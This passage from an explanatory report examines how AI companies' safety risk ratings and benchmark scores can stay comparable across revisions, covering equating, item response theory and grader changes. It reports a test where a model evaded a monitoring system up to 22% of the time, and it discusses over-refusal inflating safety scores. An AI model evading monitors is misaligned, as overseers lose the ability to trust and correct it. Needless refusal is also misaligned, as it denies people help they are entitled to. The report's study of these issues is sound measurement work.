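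The threshold for automated AI research is harder to follow because Anthropic revised it in both April and July. Under the July version, the threshold is not crossed if AI tools merely offset a slowdown. Suppose AI capabilities improve by 10 points a year, as they always have, but would improve by only 5 without AI's help. AI has doubled the rate of progress compared with what it would otherwise be, but progress is no faster than before. Anthropic concluded in both April and September that the threshold had not been crossed, but the September conclusion was based on a more precise definition.

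### From "very low" to "low"

In April, Anthropic gave a rating of "very low" to the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models, meaning models that act against their developers' intentions. It raised the rating to "low" in its August Risk Report and kept it at "low" in the September card for Mythos 5.1. The definition of the threat stayed essentially the same, so rewording does not explain the increase.

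Anthropic attributed the change to greater uncertainty after companies disclosed incidents involving models' behavior in cybersecurity tests, but it still thought its arguments probably supported a lower rating. The change is therefore weak evidence that Claude models became more dangerous between April and August. The risk may have been just as high in April, and Anthropic may have been too confident in its assessment then.

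A risk label can also stay the same while the evidence changes. Anthropic rated Mythos Preview's risk "very low" but added that it was higher than for previous models. In September, the label stayed at "low" although Mythos 5.1 was better at some forms of concealment. In one test, Mythos 5.1 evaded a monitoring system 22% of the time without lengthy reasoning, compared with 15% for Mythos Preview against the weaker monitor used in April. With lengthy reasoning, Mythos 5.1 succeeded 13.9% of the time. Anthropic judged that this did not significantly weaken its case. That may be right, but readers can weigh the difference only because the card includes the numbers.

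The rating for catastrophic risk from CB-1 also rose from "very low" to "low" between the two cards. Anthropic refers readers to the Risk Report for its reasons. Wider access could be one of them, since only selected partners could use Mythos Preview, while the September model went on general release with extra safeguards.

### Linking the old and new labels

A company that changes its framework could publish a table that links each old threshold to the new one and lists any abilities that no longer have a level. It could also reclassify its previous model under the new rules using existing evidence, so that any change in the label would come from the definition. If it then judged its next model under the same rules, any difference between the two models' levels would come from the evidence.

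Rating earlier models again under a new definition would take little work, because a framework covers only a handful of leading models and a change of definition needs no new tests. The old evidence will sometimes be insufficient to judge a model against a new threshold, and "not determined" is a useful answer in those cases.

The companies already document some of the changes between versions of their frameworks. OpenAI listed 12 changes in its 2025 framework and gave reasons for many, but none of the entries gives a model's risk level under both versions. Anthropic's policy requires the company to record the differences between versions. It has published marked-up comparisons for several small revisions, but its list of versions includes none for version 3.0, which was a complete rewrite. A table of thresholds would be more useful for that version, because a marked-up copy would be hard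 to read.

Both companies also use fixed baselines, which make results easier to compare over time. OpenAI measures a model's help to novice weapon-makers against the tools available in 2021, and Anthropic's weapons tests use a 2023 baseline. A model's label therefore does not improve just because other dangerous models have become common, as it could with MLCommons' moving reference.

### What the law requires

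California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework. A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI asks signatories for a change log describing how and why they updated their framework. Neither the law nor the code requires a company to reclassify its earlier models.

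These duties may not apply to every document that readers rely on. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published separately in May 2026, explains how the company's practices align with the California law and the EU code, and notes that the Preparedness Framework may define catastrophic risk differently (OpenAI, 2026). In Anthropic's separate compliance framework, catastrophic risk includes a single incident that kills more than 50 people or causes $1 billion in damage, whereas its Responsible Scaling Policy is concerned with the most extreme harms, such as threats to human existence. If the legal duty applies only to the compliance document, a company could redefine its better-known risk levels without being legally required to justify the change.

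## Ways to keep an AI safety score comparable

A company can link results from before and after a revision more exactly when they are percentage scores than when they are risk labels. It can calculate how much the revision changed the score by giving an old model the new test, regrading answers it has already collected, or keeping some questions unchanged. The right method depends on what the company changed and which records it kept.

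### Two models and two test versions

Suppose a company replaces both its model and its safety test between two reports. Each version of the test has 1,000 prompts, and these are invented failure rates:

| | Old test | New test |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 4% (published) | 7% |
| New model | 3% | 5% (published) |

Readers of the two reports see failures rise from 4% to 5%, yet the new model does better than the old one on both tests. Retesting the old model, as Anthropic does, splits the published change into two parts:

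published change = effect of the new test on the old model + difference between the models on the new test

5 − 4 = (7 − 4) + (5 − 7) = 3 − 2

The harder test added 3 points and the better model removed 2. Using the new model's score on the old test gives another split, (3 − 4) + (5 − 3), in which the better model removed 1 point and the harder test added 2. Both splits are correct, because the new model is 1 point better at avoiding harm when measured on the old test and 2 points better when measured on the new one.

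A company that can do only one extra test run should use it to score the old model on the new test, because readers mostly care about harm as people define it now. But without the new model's score on the old test, nobody can tell whether the gap between the models depends on the test, and that dependence makes chained differences drift.

Both models answer the same prompts, so only the prompts on which they differ affect the comparison. Suppose that, on the new test, 30 prompts trip up only the old model and 10 trip up only the new one. The standard error of the difference is:

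√[(30 + 10) − (30 − 10)² ÷ 1,000] ÷ 1,000 = 0.63 points

With two separate sets of 1,000 prompts, the standard error would be 1.06 points, and the 2-point improvement would be just under two standard errors instead of more than three. The effect of changing the test is harder to measure because the old and new prompts differ. In this example, the 3-point effect on the old model has a standard error of about 1 point.

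### Regrading stored responses

Some revisions do not require running the old model again:

| What the company changes | What to do with the old model |
|---|---|
| Merges, splits, drops or reweights categories | Recalculate from the stored verdicts |
| Changes the definition of harm or the grader | Regrade the stored responses |
| Adds prompts or a category | Run the old model on the new prompts |
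| Changes the tools, the simulated user or the length limit | Run the old model on the whole test again |

Splitting a category is easier in AI safety tests than in crime or health statistics, where old records may lack the necessary detail. Most safety tests assign categories to prompts, so staff can sort the prompts into the new categories once and recalculate every old model's scores.

A company can regrade responses only if it stored each one in full, including any actions the model took, along with the settings and the grader's verdict. A length limit can also prevent some regrading. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) collected answers from up to 192 models and cut each one off at 1,024 tokens (a token is a short piece of text, often part of a word). That is usually enough to tell whether a model refused, but some answers would end too early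 to grade under a later rule based on whether the full answer contained usable instructions.

When a test adds new tools or changes its simulated users, the old model has to be run again because these changes affect what a model does. If a company gives its models a web browser, old transcripts that contain only text can't show how the old model would have used it. In a long conversation, each message from the simulated user depends on the model's last reply, so replacing the simulated user changes everything that follows. If the old model can't use the new tool at all, that part of the test has to start a new series, as the fraud questions did in the British crime survey.

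### Replacing the grader

Companies often have to replace an AI grader because its developer has updated or withdrawn it. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), an audit of AI models that mark essays, found that upgrading a model to a newer version moved scores by up to 13% of the scale. The researchers lost access to one grader partway through the study. The audit recommends fixing the grader's version, having it re-mark the same essays on a schedule, and linking two versions' scales before combining their scores.

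A repeated set of just 20 essays revealed four of the five shifts in that audit. Safety tests need a much larger set, because a safe-or-unsafe verdict carries less information than an essay mark out of 1,000. If a new grader changes 3% of verdicts, a set of 20 responses has a 54% chance of showing no change at all (0.97²⁰). With 200 responses, that chance falls to about 0.2%.

Running both graders on the same responses measures how much switching graders changes the score, but people have to label some responses to find out which grader is right. If the graders disagree on 40 of 1,000 responses, reading those 40 will show which one is more accurate where they differ. Both graders may make the same mistakes on the other responses, so people should also read a random sample of those. Running one grader repeatedly and averaging the results can't replace human labels, because the average keeps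 any bias the grader has.

A correction for a new grader may also depend on the model being tested. *Know Thy Judge*, a study of commonly used safety graders, found that even a change in the style of a model's output can affect how well the graders perform. A new model that writes differently could therefore get a different score for equally harmful answers. The labeled set should include responses from the newest model as well as older ones.

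### Retired models and harmful records

Outside testers lose access to a model when its developer withdraws it, though the developer can keep a copy for its own tests. Open models avoid this problem because anyone can keep a copy. For other models, the developer or an outside tester could run the model, before it is withdrawn, on the current test and on reserve prompts intended for later versions of the test. Testers could then compare its stored answers with those of later models.

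A model that is still available under its old name may have changed. Companies that serve models over the internet can alter the software or compress the model without announcing it. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested a way to detect such changes by comparing new answers with stored ones. They collected answers to 500 chosen prompts from 16 online services and correctly identified 13 of 14 distinct models. The other two services appeared to offer the same model, and the method rightly did not tell them apart. A company rerunning an old model could make the same check before attributing any difference to the test.

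Storing responses is risky because the answers most useful for regrading include the most dangerous ones, such as working instructions for a weapon. A company can store those files separately and restrict access to them. If that is still too risky, or the law forbids keeping the material, graders can record detailed facts before deleting it, such as whether the model refused, gave partial help or finished the task. They could then apply a later rule, such as one that counts partial help as harmful, without the original text, as long as the rule depends only on facts they recorded.

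### Anchor items and linear equating

Schools and licensing boards have long had to compare people who took different versions of an exam. The methods for putting the versions on one scale are called equating. The simplest useful version, linear equating, treats two scores as equivalent if they are the same number of standard deviations from the average:

y = mean of new scores + (SD of new scores ÷ SD of old scores) × (x − mean of old scores)

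Here x is a score on the old version, y is the equivalent score on the new one, and SD is the standard deviation. The averages must come from the same models tested on both versions, or from comparable groups of models.

Suppose several models took both versions. Their failure rates average 6% on the old version, with a standard deviation of 2 points, and 11% on the new one, with a standard deviation of 3. A retired model failed 3% of the old test, which is equivalent to:

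11 + (3 ÷ 2) × (3 − 6) = 6.5%

A new model that fails 5% of the new test appears worse than the retired model, but the link suggests it is 1.5 points better.

*Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) points out that AI models can answer every question in a large collection, which people rarely can, so the same models can connect all the parts of a test. The difficulty is having enough models. In *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, Costa (2026) examined a link between two versions of a test by METR, an AI evaluation organization, and seven models had scores on both. The test measures a model's time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that the model completes about half the time.

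On a logarithmic scale, Costa's line had a slope of 1.206, with a 95% interval from 1.021 to 1.390. For two models whose old scores differed by a factor of 16, the new scores would differ by a factor of about 28 (16 to the power of 1.206). A single comparability ratio assumes a slope of 1, so it would leave the factor at 16. But seven models are too few to estimate the slope precisely. Costa estimates that reliably detecting a 10% departure from 1 would take about 31 models, if they were as spread out and their scores as noisy as in this sample.

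The choice of scale matters too. For six models tested on both MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and its harder successor, the slope was 1.31 on ordinary percentages but 0.98 on log odds (the logarithm of the success rate divided by the failure rate). Straight lines on percentages can also give impossible values near zero. In the invented example above, a new model that failed 1% of the new test would have an equivalent old failure rate of −0.7%.

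Anchor items are questions that stay the same from one version of a test to the next. With them, evaluators can compare models that took different versions, without any model taking both in full. The models' scores on the anchors can be compared directly, and the anchors can also link scores on the rest of the test. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) cites the first two versions of Hugging Face's public ranking of AI models as a case where scores were not linked, and suggests that a benchmark partly shared by both versions could have linked them.

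### Item response theory

Item response theory (IRT) estimates how difficult each question is and how well each model does, both on the same scale. In a common form for safety tests, the probability that a model responds safely is:

P(safe) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

θ is the model's safety level and b is the prompt's difficulty. When they are equal, the model responds safely half the time. The number a, called discrimination, sets how sharply the prompt separates safer models from less safe ones. In the simpler Rasch model, which Stanford CRFM's *Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-Based Evaluation* (2025) uses to test AI models more cheaply, only the difference between θ and b matters.

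The zero point of the scale is arbitrary. Suppose analysts set it at the average of whichever models they tested. If the models tested on the new version are safer on average, every anchor will look easier, even though its wording is the same:

| Anchor prompt | Difficulty, old analysis | Difficulty, new analysis | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.0 | −1.6 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 0.2 | −0.3 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 1.1 | 0.4 | 0.7 |

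The average difference is 0.6, so under the Rasch model analysts add 0.6 to every new value to put it on the old scale. A new model with a level of 1.3 then has a level of 1.9, which makes it safer than an old model with a level of 1.5, although it appeared less safe before the adjustment. For a prompt with a difficulty of zero on the old scale, the new model would respond safely 87% of the time and the old one 82%.

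Suppose a fourth anchor's difficulty fell from 0.5 to −2.0 because its text had leaked into the newer models' training data. Including it would raise the average difference to about 1.1 and more than double the apparent improvement. Analysts should therefore investigate any anchor that moves much further than the others before using it in the link. If all the anchors leaked, they might move together, and this check would miss the problem.

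Real links use many more anchors. In *Growing Pains*, Habba, Itzhak and colleagues simulated adding new question sets one at a time while holding the parameters of earlier anchors fixed. With 100 anchors from each set, they predicted models' full scores to within 2–3 percentage points on average, without rerunning any old model. On one of their two collections, the method needed roughly 100 reference models to work reliably. *Bayesian Consensus Calibration of Continuously Evolving IRT Item Banks* (2026) describes a related method that also carries forward the uncertainty of each link, so the margin of error covers the links as well as the models' answers.

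An error of 2–3 points is acceptable for a broad ranking but too large for tracking many safety trends. The overall gap between Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.6, for example, was only 1.43 points. A direct comparison is better when companies can still run the old model.

### Many tests on one scale

The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI, uses this approach to combine 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*, though it measures general ability rather than safety. Epoch AI says most benchmarks become too easy within one to three years, so no single one could show progress over a long period.

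The index uses nearly the same formula as above, but with whole benchmarks in place of prompts and the average score in place of a probability. Models tested on several benchmarks link those benchmarks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), the original analysis, used 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, less than a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs.

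The formula allows for benchmarks that respond differently to the same progress. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the example of WeirdML and ARC-AGI, which have the same difficulty but different slopes. When a model's index value rises from 140 to 150, its expected score rises from 39% to 59% on WeirdML and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI. A reader who saw only the raw scores might think ARC-AGI had recorded much faster progress.

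Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. It found that the best models had gained 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 for models that do not reason at length before answering.

Epoch AI recalculates all the scores in the index together, including past ones, when new results arrive. It warns users that a model's score can shift slightly even if the model's own data have not changed, so anyone quoting a score should give the date.

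A single number leaves out differences in what models are good at. Ho and colleagues found that some Claude models did better on a coding benchmark than expected from their overall ability and worse on one involving images, while Gemini models showed roughly the reverse. The researchers accepted this simplification because the rankings broadly matched people's experience of the models.

### Does safety fit one scale?

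The evidence so far is that safety benchmarks do not all measure a single trait. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues fitted item response theory (IRT) models to eight safety benchmarks with a total of 5,255 prompts. A single underlying factor explained 47% of the variation between models and fitted the data poorly, while three factors explained 77%. The researchers called the three factors refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm, but they caution that these names only summarize which tests go together.

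Some safety scores move in opposite directions. Models that did well on HarmBench, which tests whether they refuse harmful requests, tended to do badly on OR-Bench-Hard, which tests whether they answer harmless requests that look dangerous. This problem is less common with ability tests, since a model that gets better at mathematics does not usually get worse at science as a result.

A composite score can hide a conflict between refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. Suppose a model scores 90% and 88% on two tests of refusing harmful requests and 80% on a test of answering harmless ones, for an average of 86%. Its successor refuses more requests of both kinds and scores 96%, 95% and 70%. The average rises to 87%, although the successor refuses 30% of the harmless requests instead of 20%.

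An old definition can therefore reward the wrong behavior for years. If a series counts every refusal as safe, developers can raise their scores by making their models less useful. One remedy is to count a success only when a model both withholds what it should and provides what it may. Solanke describes a benchmark, NESSiE, that does this with paired tasks, so a model that always refuses fails. A company can also calculate such a score for past models if its prompts include both kinds of request and it has stored the responses.

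*Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues, 2026) fitted a separate scale to each of six benchmarks. This worked better, in that each scale closely reproduced the ranking from ordinary scores. But a good fit does not show that a scale measures safety. One of the six benchmarks consists of multiple-choice questions about biology that could help someone make a weapon, and it counts correct answers as unsafe, so a model would move down the scale just by knowing more biology.

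Spagliardi and colleagues also warn that a prompt's estimated difficulty depends on the models tested. A link based on today's models may fail for later ones, just as comparability ratios for causes of death went out of date. For now, the most defensible approach is to keep a separate scale for each kind of behavior and re-estimate prompt difficulty whenever the models change substantially.

### Leaked prompts and perfect scores

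Fixed prompts make the best anchors, but they can leak into training data. *Benchmark Health Index* (2026) notes that refreshing the questions reduces this risk but makes scores less comparable over time. A tester can limit that effect by keeping the anchors secret and replacing a quarter of them at each revision. Consecutive versions would then share three-quarters of their anchors, and no anchor would last more than four versions.

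Older models can help detect whether anchor prompts have leaked into training data. Suppose a tester writes fresh prompts to match the anchors, and a model trained before the anchors existed fails 6% of both sets. A new model fails 2% of the anchors and 5% of the fresh prompts. Since the two sets were equally hard for the old model, the new model's 3-point advantage on the anchors probably comes from training on them or on very similar prompts. In that case, its real improvement is closer to 1 point than to 4.

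Near-perfect scores also make it hard to rank the best models. In the data that Spagliardi and colleagues used, 67 of 77 models scored above 95% on one test of 1,000 prompts. IRT spread these models over a wide range of estimated safety levels, but the estimates at the top of that range depend on very few answers. A model with one failure in 1,000 has log odds of 6.9, and a second failure would cut that to 6.2. Harder prompts would separate the best models more reliably.

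Many IRT methods drop prompts that nearly every model passes, because those prompts do not help rank models. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026), for example, builds its anchor set from prompts that at least one reference model passes between 20% and 80% of the time, and generates new prompts for models outside the range. Dropping the easy prompts is efficient for ranking but risky for a safety series, because prompts that every current model passes can still reveal a later decline.

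The test should keep such prompts and include many of them. If a model fails none of 300 prompts, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 1%, at 95% confidence. Lowering that limit to 0.1% takes about 3,000 prompts without a failure.

### What to publish

Results for each category let readers see whether a change in the total comes from one new harm or from many. They also let readers recalculate the total with their own weights. Suppose a model fails 1% of prompts about hate and 5% of prompts about self-harm. If 80% of the test prompts are about hate and 20% are about self-harm, the overall failure rate is 1.8%. If the next version of the test has equal numbers of each, the rate rises to 3%, even though the model behaves as before.

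A company can keep its total safety score comparable by giving each harm category a fixed, published weight. The weights could be equal or reflect how serious and common the harms are. Yu and colleagues show that this choice matters. When they accounted for how often people make each kind of request, systems with similar benchmark scores could differ tenfold in implied risk. A new category has no earlier weight, so the company should publish one total with it and another without it.

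A test can also combine a stable core of secret anchor prompts for long-established harms with a part that changes freely to cover new ones. When a new harm appears, the company can start testing for it at once and move it into the core at the next scheduled revision. If the definition of harm changes, the company can keep the core's prompts, regrade the stored responses, and publish scores under both the old and new definitions for a while.

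Version numbers should distinguish changes that affect scores from those that do not. Correcting a typo might change version 3.1 to 3.2, while a new grader or category would change it to 4.0. Solanke recommends that benchmarks publish a register of exactly what each score measures, who or what grades it, and how the results are combined. The register could also state how much each revision changed the score of at least one retested model.

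If companies published results for each prompt, outsiders could do much of this work. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) shows that such data can be used to identify faulty questions, including some on which otherwise strong models do worse than weak ones. Testers could then replace only the faulty questions. A company that keeps its prompts secret can still publish the verdict on each one under a code number.

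Companies should announce revisions before they have test results for the new model. Otherwise, they could choose the revision that makes the model look best, and readers couldn't tell. Announcing early also gives outside testers time to run the old version once more.

### What an overlap would cost

Comparing two models on two test versions normally needs only two extra runs, the old model on the new test and the new model on the old one. The table estimates their cost if both versions have the same number of prompts, every answer uses the full 1,024 tokens that Fonseca Rivera and colleagues allowed, and a million tokens of output cost $25, which is an assumed price:

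| Test | Prompts | Extra responses | Cost of responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 400 | 800 | $20 |
| Fonseca Rivera and colleagues' eight benchmarks | 5,255 | 10,510 | $269 |
| AIR-Bench 2024 | 5,694 | 11,388 | $292 |
| MLCommons' official English test | 12,000 | 24,000 | $614 |

If an AI grader reads 1,500 tokens per response at $5 per million, grading adds $180 to the cost of the largest test in the table, for a total of about $800. If the models reason at length and use ten times as many tokens, the responses cost about $6,100. Having people check 500 responses at five minutes each would take 42 hours. Long simulated conversations and tests in which models use tools for hours would cost much more.

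Shorter tests could cut these costs. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that about ten well-chosen prompts could estimate some benchmark scores, a saving of 97–99%. But their fixed tests of 25 prompts had typical errors of 4 to 7 percentage points, several times larger than most differences between models in Anthropic's system cards. Short tests are useful for frequent checks while a model is in training, but a company that used one to link two published versions would lose most of the precision it needs to save a few hundred dollars.
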